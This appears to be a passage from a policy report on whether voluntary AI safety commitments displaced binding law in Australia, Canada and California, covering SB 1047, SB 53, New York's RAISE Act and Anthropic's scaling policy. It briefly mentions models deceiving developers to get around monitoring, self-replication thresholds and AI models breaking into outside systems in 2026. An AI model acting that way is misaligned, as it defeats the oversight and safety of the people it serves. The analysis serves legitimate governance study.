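On 5 September 2024 Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard containing ten "guardrails" for organisations that use or supply AI. The same day he released a paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for the most capable general-purpose models.

Nine of the ten guardrails were essentially the same in Australia's voluntary standard and its proposed mandatory version. They included managing risks, testing systems, keeping people able to intervene, telling users when they are dealing with AI and keeping records. The tenth guardrail in the voluntary standard asked organisations to consult the people their systems affect, while the mandatory version would have made them demonstrate compliance through a formal assessment.

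For an organisation that already followed the standard in full, a law would therefore have added little beyond requiring proof of compliance and setting penalties, which is the condition for displacement in Maxwell and colleagues' model. But most organisations were not close to full compliance. A survey that Husic cited at the launch found that 78% of Australian businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but only 29% were.

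The Australian standard had no signatories. Any organisation could adopt all or part of it without telling the government. The standard was more official guidance than a set of company promises, so Australia is a less direct test of voluntary commitments than Canada.

### Why Australia dropped the mandatory version

The Labor government won re-election in May 2025 with a larger majority, and Husic lost his post. That August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended in an interim report that ministers pause the mandatory guardrails until they had reviewed existing laws for gaps. The commission regarded AI-specific rules as a last resort and estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. In October the government replaced the ten voluntary guardrails with shorter guidance that sets out six practices.

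Under the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, ministers would neither make the guardrails mandatory nor write a standalone AI law, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. Instead they would "continue to build on Australia's robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks", as quoted in IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. A new AI Safety Institute would test AI systems and monitor their risks. *Australia's national AI plan has just been released* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) called the decision "a major reversal". 9News' *Australia to 'Accelerate' Broad Adoption of AI Under New National Plan* (2025) described it as a pause, and the law firm Maddocks noted that the government had left room for targeted reforms or new laws as risks emerged. The guardrails had not become law by late 2026.

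In place of the guardrails, ministers offered existing binding laws on subjects such as privacy and consumer protection. Promoting responsible practices remained one of the plan's aims, but ministers did not justify the decision by claiming that businesses had adopted the voluntary standard. It is fair to ask whether existing laws are adequate for AI, and the Productivity Commission had wanted the government to answer that before deciding on the guardrails. But that question is separate from whether the voluntary standard displaced binding regulation.

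### Comparing the two decisions

Australia is better evidence for displacement than Canada because its government chose to drop the mandatory guardrails even though no election or prorogation had stopped them. Ministers had a large majority in the lower house, a detailed proposal and a nearly identical voluntary text. Without the voluntary text, dropping the guardrails would have left Australian businesses with much less official guidance on using AI safely, and ministers might have found the decision harder to defend.

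However, the Productivity Commission's advice explains the decision at least as well. It came four months before the plan and recommended much the same course, based on the cost of new rules and how far existing laws already applied. A government relying on the voluntary standard in place of a law would also have had good reason to measure how many businesses followed it and to strengthen it when uptake was disappointing, but the Australian government shortened it. Cabinet papers might show that officials saw the standard as a substitute for a law, but nothing ministers said in public shows this.

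The Canadian government had explicitly promised that the code would lead to a law. But AIDA would almost certainly have died in January 2025 even without the code. The code more plausibly displaced regulation afterwards, when Solomon chose not to bring the bill back. Without the code, Canada would have had nothing written specifically for generative AI after AIDA died, and he might have felt more pressure to replace the bill. The response to Tumbler Ridge makes this less convincing, because when public pressure rose, the government proposed binding rules for chatbots even though it already had the voluntary code and new promises from OpenAI.

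The timing also suggests that the two countries acted for reasons they shared with Britain. All three governments turned away from general AI laws during 2025, although their voluntary arrangements had little in common. Britain was testing unreleased models from the leading developers, Canada had a code that most of those developers had not signed, and Australia had guidance that nobody was asked to sign. If confidence in voluntary measures had driven the change, Britain should have had much more reason to drop its plans than the other two. But all three governments worried about economic growth and about regulating more strictly than the United States. Critics could answer that even a weak code gives a government an excuse not to legislate, but a government looking for an excuse had probably already decided against the law.

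## California's SB 1047: what opponents and the governor gave as reasons

California's SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill, passed both houses of the legislature in August 2024, whereas binding rules in Canada and Australia never reached a final vote in parliament. The bill failed only because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so voluntary commitments could have stopped it only by influencing him. Newsom and many of the bill's opponents put their reasons in writing, so readers can check whether they cited those commitments.

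### What the bill required

State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. An earlier proposal of his would have required AI companies to "practice responsible scaling", according to *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, a press release from his office. Anthropic also uses the phrase "responsible scaling" for its own safety rules.

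The final text of the bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The computing threshold matched the one in President Biden's executive order.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harms" and when it would order a shutdown. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The developer would also have had to follow its protocol and publish it, apart from sensitive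 passages.

The bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. Developers would have needed an independent audit every year from 2026 and would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. The bill would also have barred them from punishing employees who warned officials about serious dangers.

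The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

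Several of the duties required "reasonable care". To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good its protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of similar companies. The companies' voluntary frameworks would therefore have helped set the legal standard, and a company with a weaker protocol than its rivals would have been easier to sue.

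### How the bill changed before it passed

The version of the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed in June was stricter. It would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government to oversee developers. Protocols had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, and from 2028 nobody could release a model without a certificate from an accredited auditor.

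Anthropic (2024) wrote to the legislature on 23 July that it could support the bill only with major changes. It wanted companies to decide what went into their safety plans. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly check that companies had published a plan, carried it out and told the truth about it. If a catastrophe happened and a poor plan had contributed to it, the company would share liability. Anthropic cited its experience with its own responsible scaling policy, which its leaders had spent months drafting but still found ambiguous in many places when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic argued that detailed legal standards might force companies to adopt measures that did not work.

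Wiener amended the bill in mid-August and said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), he dropped the Frontier Model Division, removed a penalty for perjury and changed the legal standard for developers. The bill kept a Board of Frontier Models with power to approve the state's guidance and audit rules. It also kept the audits, which would now begin two years earlier, but developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

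In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. Russell Wald of Stanford's AI institute still opposed the bill and told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments appeared to be "more about optics than substance".

These changes could count as partial displacement, because a binding rule became weaker and Anthropic used its voluntary framework to argue for weakening it. But Anthropic did not claim that voluntary frameworks made a law unnecessary. It wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. Its main objection was that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked best, an argument it could have made without a framework of its own.

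The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### What opponents wrote

Many opponents wanted the federal government to take the lead. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that dangers such as biological weapons were a national security matter, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation. The US Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby, argued in its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal efforts. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats in Congress, wrote that they had defended their state's privacy and clean air laws against federal preemption but thought California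 should defer to Congress on this subject.

This argument was weak because Congress had not passed a law. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally deal with the problem but doubted that it would. He said that if California had waited for Congress on data privacy, its residents would have had no protection.

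Other opponents thought the state should punish people who misuse AI rather than regulate how models are developed. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, and seven other organisations told Newsom that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse" and that the harms it addressed were "entirely theoretical". The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a coalition of 14 business groups, compared the bill to requiring an engine's designer to guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous car with it.

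Anthropic had already explained in July why it disagreed. It argued that a laptop manufacturer cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help, and so has a duty to look for catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it. The strength of this argument depends partly on how well such training works, especially once outsiders can modify the model.

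In a letter of 7 August, Representative Zoe Lofgren warned that developers would stop releasing model weights if SB 1047 made them liable for what other people did with their models, and that "kill switches" would discourage start-ups from building products on other companies' models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The Assembly committee had partly addressed the second concern in June by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, which excluded models that start-ups had downloaded. Her first concern was harder to answer because the final bill still made developers responsible for many modified copies of their models.

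Several opponents predicted that AI companies would leave California or keep their models out of the state. Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Newsom on 15 August that the bill created "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit", Pluribus News reported. They said they would support a veto. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "ill-informed", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*.

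### How often opponents cited the commitments

The companies' 2023 commitments to the White House were a minor theme in these letters. The California Chamber of Commerce mentioned them once, writing that many of its members had supported them, along with Biden's executive order and an earlier one by Newsom, to show that they favoured responsible AI development. The coalition did not say that the commitments made a law unnecessary, and it offered to support "an Executive Order or bill next year".

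OpenAI came closer to presenting the commitments as an alternative. It mentioned them twice, first in a list of federal and international efforts on AI safety. Later it wrote that it had "signed on to" Biden's executive order, which it said had included voluntary commitments. This was inaccurate, since companies do not sign executive orders and the pledge came three months before the order. OpenAI said the commitments had reinforced its existing practices and helped to "standardize and formalize safety efforts across the industry". But it used them mainly as evidence that the federal government was already acting, and it asked for federal regulation.

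SIIA, a software industry association, and the Consumer Technology Association jointly argued that leading companies were already working closely with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body developing ways to test models, and called this a sensible way to make frontier models safer (SIIA, 2024). This was an argument for voluntary cooperation with a government agency, but it did not name any pledge.

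| Letter | Use of voluntary commitments |
|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce | One sentence on members' support for the White House pledge |
| OpenAI | Two passages on the White House pledge, as part of federal efforts |
| SIIA | No pledge, but cites companies' work with the US AI Safety Institute |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | None |
| NetChoice | None |
| Lofgren, from House Science Committee Democrats | None |
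| Lofgren and Eshoo | None |
| Anthropic, July | Cites company frameworks and the Seoul pledge to show that the bill's core was workable |
| Anthropic, August | Cites company frameworks, and their gaps, as a reason for a legal duty |

Opponents may have had a tactical reason to say little about the voluntary commitments. The bill mainly required developers to write a safety plan and test models for catastrophic risks, which the largest developers had already said they would do. A company that pointed this out would have invited the question of why it objected to a law requiring the same thing.

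### The veto message

In his message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model. It would have held large systems to strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not they handled sensitive data or critical decisions.

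Newsom also wanted better evidence. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", but he thought the rules should rest on "empirical evidence and science". For example, he cited the US AI Safety Institute's forthcoming guidance on national security risks and his agencies' studies of threats to California's infrastructure.

The governor's criticism of the threshold had some basis. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the bill's computing power threshold, but it could not have lowered the $100 million minimum cost. A cheap but dangerous model would have stayed outside the law until the legislature amended it. Still, this was a reason to add rules for smaller models, and the veto left the larger ones without rules too.

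Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, did not believe Newsom's explanation that the bill covered too few models. He argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a broader bill, and noted that the governor had earlier worried about a "chilling effect" on small developers. Mowshowitz suspected the real reasons were concern for the industry, successful lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions. He had no direct evidence of Newsom's motives, but the governor's earlier remarks fit a general fear of overregulation better than a wish for a broader bill.

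Newsom did not mention the companies' commitments in his veto message, but several of the opponents' other arguments appear there. One was the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint, made three weeks earlier, that a threshold based on size and cost would leave cheaper models unchecked. Lofgren had written that she supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same words to describe the federal institute's work, which suggests that her objections had reached his office. However, he rejected the claim that California should leave the subject to the federal government, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

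### The same promises on both sides

Wiener relied on the companies' promises in his arguments much more than his opponents did. In his reply to OpenAI, he said the bill asked large AI companies "to do what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risks. When the bill passed, he said in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". The Assembly committee had argued in June that the requirements were "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. A group of supporters that included The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, described the bill as building on the White House commitments.

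After the veto, Wiener called the companies' commitments "admirable" but said in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that such promises "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". A pledge can be unenforceable and still show that its goals are achievable, and Senator Blumenthal had said both of the White House pledge in 2023. Anthropic gave Newsom a similar reason for a legal duty, telling him that some companies had no safety framework, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing prevented them from making misleading statements about what they did.

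Wiener exaggerated how closely the bill followed the promises. The White House pledge did not require independent audits or the ability to shut a model down, and it created no liability. A company could therefore support the pledge and oppose the bill without contradicting itself. SIIA argued that no standards existed for measuring the risks of frontier models. If so, a developer could test a model carefully and still not know whether a court would find that it had taken reasonable care, a legal risk it did not face under a voluntary commitment.

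A law that resembles what companies have already promised to do is less of a burden on them, as Wiener argued, but it also adds less. Opponents could have argued that SB 1047 was therefore unnecessary, which is how self-regulation prevents laws in the model by Maxwell and colleagues. To be convincing, they would have needed to show that companies were keeping their promises, and nobody had systematically checked by September 2024. Most opponents argued instead that the bill demanded too much.

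Wiener was open to some voluntary agreements. In 2026, he and two other state legislators called on AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. But they wanted independent verification, which the 2023 pledge lacked.

### Whether the commitments displaced the bill

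SB 1047 came closer to becoming law than the failed proposals in Congress, Britain, Canada or Australia, since it needed only Newsom's signature. Legislators could have overridden his veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but the bill had received 48 votes in the Assembly, six short of the 54 required.

The voluntary commitments probably helped the bill reach Newsom. When critics called its requirements impractical, Wiener and other supporters could reply that companies had already agreed to similar duties or tried them. Leading companies' experience with their own frameworks also helped persuade Anthropic that the amended bill was workable.

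Newsom would probably have vetoed the bill even if the companies had made no voluntary commitments. He had warned against overregulation earlier in the year, and prominent Democrats, OpenAI, Meta and much of California's business lobby opposed the bill for other reasons. In the opponents' letters, the White House pledge appeared in one sentence from the California Chamber of Commerce and two passages from OpenAI, and their main arguments did not depend on it.

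If voluntary industry cooperation indirectly helped displace binding regulation, it most plausibly did so through the US AI Safety Institute. Newsom presented the institute's work as part of a better-informed approach, and Anthropic expected its guidance to be non-binding and to draw on collaboration with AI companies. Without that cooperation, Newsom would have had less to cite. But he could still have cited his own agencies' studies, and he did not have to choose between the bill and the institute, because SB 1047 itself directed developers to consider the institute's guidance.

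Newsom's veto message also cannot include everything that influenced him. He said of the bill that "it depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. A company may have cited its voluntary safety commitments to him in private, and Newsom had a political reason not to repeat the argument, since telling voters to trust AI companies would have been hard to defend. There is no evidence that this happened.

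The legislature had voted to codify the core of the companies' promises, but Newsom vetoed the bill. His objections did not rule out a narrower attempt. The state passed SB 53 in 2025, drawing on recommendations from experts Newsom had convened, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, another release from Wiener's office.

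## Responsible scaling policies and the state laws built on them

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Several of them were already doing so voluntarily. Anthropic had published the first of these frameworks, its responsible scaling policy, in September 2023. People who feared an AI catastrophe soon began arguing over whether such policies would lead to laws or delay them. California and New York have since passed laws requiring such frameworks, so some of the predictions made in that debate can now be checked.

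### How the first policy worked

Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled its policy on the safety levels that American laboratories use for handling dangerous biological materials. Each AI Safety Level described what a model could do and the safeguards it would then need. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, on level 2. The model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much to what people could find with a search engine. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

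The policy worked in four steps:

1. Anthropic described a dangerous ability in advance. For self-replication, a model crossed the threshold if it succeeded at half of a set of test tasks.
2. It tested models for that ability during training. It did so whenever "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better training methods, had grown fourfold, and also every three months.
3. A model that reached level 3 needed stronger safeguards. To continue training, Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. To release the model, it had to show that leading experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.
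4. If the security measures were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training. It could resume if a closer look showed that the test had been too cautious. Otherwise it had to define the next level and put the missing measures in place first.

Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, aiming for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the warning point and the danger point. A model that fell just short of the warning point in one test could grow fourfold in effective compute before the next, which would still leave it a factor of 1.5 below the danger point. This margin depends on an accurate estimate of where the danger begins, and Anthropic acknowledged that designing such tests was a new field.

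Anthropic controlled every step. It wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and judged whether an alarm was false. It could rewrite the policy with its board's approval, after consulting a trust it had set up to help oversee the company. It had not yet defined level 4. The promise to pause made the policy more than a plan for testing. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said the pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

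OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The company promised to rate its models from low to critical risk in four areas, including hacking and weapons of mass destruction, and to release only those that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which it planned to implement fully by early 2025. Eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, as Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

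### The argument in 2023

Paul Christiano helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies with ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities and that advised Anthropic on its policy. In an October 2023 essay, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he argued that companies adopting such policies made effective regulation more likely, because a published policy would give outsiders something specific to criticise and create urgency about protections the company did not yet have. He said he would have serious reservations if he thought the policies made regulation harder. He also wrote that they were no substitute for regulation, because some companies would not adopt them and nobody would oversee them adequately.

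Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and married to Anthropic's president, made a related case in *We're Not Ready*. He preferred a worldwide pause but did not expect one. He saw scaling policies as a compromise, since people who thought the dangers were remote could still agree to stop if tests found those dangers.

Siméon Campos, founder of the non-profit SaferAI, replied with the essay *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. In established risk management, an organisation first decides how likely and how severe a harm it will tolerate, then shows that it is below that limit. Anthropic's thresholds instead described a model's abilities, and left the company to decide how much risk remained. Campos thought the policies delivered much less than the name "responsible scaling" implied, and expected them to do harm by default. The campaign group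 ControlAI objected that the policies let companies keep building more powerful models under their own rules, and gave governments a reason to wait.

The critics were right about the thresholds. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty left it with a weak case.

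Anthropic's policy changed how the company acted. Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, and it says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons. That is the company's own account, but the filters exist, and some competitors have built similar ones. Christiano and ControlAI disagreed mainly about how such policies affect governments, and the state laws are better evidence on that.

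### From the governor's report to SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. They published it on 17 June 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the group pointed to the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer, as a reason to make AI companies share their internal risk assessments. The group also recommended requiring developers to report incidents, and discussed independent evaluation.

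Wiener's new bill drew on the report. It keeps SB 1047's computing threshold and puts its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its weights and the risks of using its models internally. The state sets no standard for any of these subjects, so a framework with high thresholds and weak safeguards could satisfy the law. In the committee's words, the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

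Legislators gave the companies' own practice as a reason to legislate. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they accepted that the major developers had made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", but found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Christiano had predicted roughly this use of the policies.

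Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter that appears in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), it said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. Anthropic had started the practice, but it warned that without a law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes. But it also praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the previous year's bill, so this was the kind of law it had asked for in July 2024.

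Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. As with SB 1047, they objected that a size threshold would miss small developers of powerful models, and they could now point to China's DeepSeek and quote the governor's experts. They also called a $1 million penalty too high for "a possible paperwork error" and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before being penalized. The legislature's analysts quoted no objection that voluntary frameworks had made a law unnecessary.

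Wiener had already given up a lot to meet the opponents' concerns. By September he had:

- dropped independent audits, which an earlier version would have required from 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers;
- replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries.

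At least one change, however, broadened the definition of a catastrophe. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that the bill had defined it as death or serious injury to more than 100 people. The final law lowered the number to 50.

### What the law added to company practice

| | Company practice before SB 53 | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
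| Safety framework | Published by leading developers | Publish and follow one, taking reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish and follow one, to the company's own standard |
| Release of a dangerous model | Some promised to hold it back | Illegal if the risk was unreasonable | No general ban |
| Independent audit | Optional | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | No common promise | Required | Not required |
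| Serious incidents | No duty to tell the state | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty for a first violation | None | 10% of the cost of computing power used in training | $1 million |

SB 53 still goes beyond what companies had promised. Developers must report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. No developer may punish safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and large developers must give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and monthly updates on the company's response. These duties also apply to large developers that never volunteered a framework or wrote only a vague one.

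The most important addition is that the attorney general can now sue a large developer for ignoring its own framework and seek up to $1 million for each violation. In 2023, Anthropic would have faced only embarrassment for skipping one of its scheduled tests. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue, so the publicity of a lawsuit may deter companies more than the fine. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, so it sets no fine for smaller ones that fail to report.

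Under the incident rules, a developer must report the loss of control over a model or the theft of its weights only if it causes death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026, nobody was reported hurt, so those break-ins probably did not meet the definition. Wiener narrowed several of these categories to cases of actual harm while the bill was in the legislature. As a result, California may not hear about some of the accidents that would give it the most useful warning.

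### New York starts stricter and ends up close by

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had written a bill closer to SB 1047. It banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

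Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amend it the following year. The amendments replaced much of the text with provisions that follow California's approach. They removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, adopted the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's, and created an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

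OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the version Hochul signed, while asking for a federal law. Other parts of the industry remained hostile. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced it would spend money against Bores's campaign for Congress.

Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed it. Legislators in Albany had already voted for a ban on dangerous releases, but they gave it up for a law modelled on California's, which was itself modelled on what companies already did. This supports critics who say that codification makes the companies' own drafts the upper limit on regulation. New York did still go further than California by adding a faster reporting deadline and a dedicated office.

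### What happens when a company weakens its framework

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state cannot reject the change, even if it weakens the framework, and from then on the company only has to follow the new version. The law therefore punishes a company for breaking its current rules but not for loosening them. Rost similarly points out that the law gives the state reports but no authority over deployment.

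In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law's benefit was that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly". This was quite accurate, as the law did not stop Anthropic from openly dropping its best-known commitment on 24 February 2026.

The previous version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new version omits this promise. It lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves some of the hardest measures to the second list. These include security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections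 would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, led the revision. In 2023 he had defended scaling policies partly as a practical way to make companies stop when a test found danger. Now he wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely", and Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop unilaterally. The withdrawal shows how much the promise depended on other companies eventually making the same commitment or governments requiring it, but it doesn't prove that the original policy delayed regulation.

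Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Williams and Freund, researchers who publish with the Centre for the Governance of AI, also disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Since its second version, the policy had contained a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. Williams and Freund still worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments and offer nothing in return.

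SB 53 played no visible part in any of this, because Anthropic had put its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and the scaling policy remained voluntary. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still leaves the requirements of SB 53 to "separate compliance frameworks". The result would have been the same if the scaling policy had been the legal document, because Anthropic published the new text and its reasons on the day the policy took effect, within the 30 days the law allows.

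There is a reasonable case for keeping two documents, because a company that can be fined for breaking any promise in its framework will make fewer and vaguer promises, and a separate voluntary policy leaves it free to aim higher. But the state then enforces the more cautious document while the public mostly hears about the more ambitious one. One provision of SB 53 applies to both by prohibiting frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk. If Anthropic had kept the promise to pause on its website while secretly ignoring it, the attorney general might have had a case, but the law offers no remedy when a company openly drops a promise.

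A dispute over OpenAI suggests that vague wording can also protect a company. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. Under SB 53, the argument was about what OpenAI had meant, whereas a regulator with its own standard could have asked whether the model was safe enough.

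No fine under SB 53 had become public by late 2026. It is too early to conclude much from that, since the law had been in force for less than a year and only the attorney general can sue. The state's first summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027.

### Whether the companies' drafts became the ceiling

SB 53 lets companies do more than it requires, and at least one, Anthropic, has kept adding to its disclosures since its old ones became compulsory. Its new risk reports also cover some models that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund note that these reports resemble the summaries California now requires. The law may have encouraged them, although Anthropic traces the idea to a report it wrote in May 2025, before the law passed.

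The objection is more convincing about legislation. Wildeford had thought that laws could build on company practice, "potentially with additional requirements." SB 53 added reporting duties and employee protections, but it gives no outsider the authority to decide that a company's safeguards are too weak. Legislators can amend the law, and from 2027 the state's technology department will advise them every year on which models and developers it should cover. The department has no duty to advise them on how strict the frameworks should be. SB 53 also bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

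Most of SB 1047 would have applied from January 2025, only a year before SB 53 took effect. The weakening of the requirements mattered much more than the delay, and it has no end date. California gave up the audits, the shutdown duty, the release ban and the chance for a court to ask whether a company's safety plan was good enough. Losing court review was arguably the most damaging, because it would have allowed the legal standard to rise as the better companies improved.

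The veto of SB 1047 probably explains more of this dilution than the voluntary frameworks do. SB 1047 drew on the same company practices as the second bill, so those practices alone cannot explain why the second bill was so much milder. After the veto, Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had rejected the stricter version, and he made further concessions to business groups whose objections had little to do with voluntary commitments. Hochul had similar power over the New York bill, which needed her signature.

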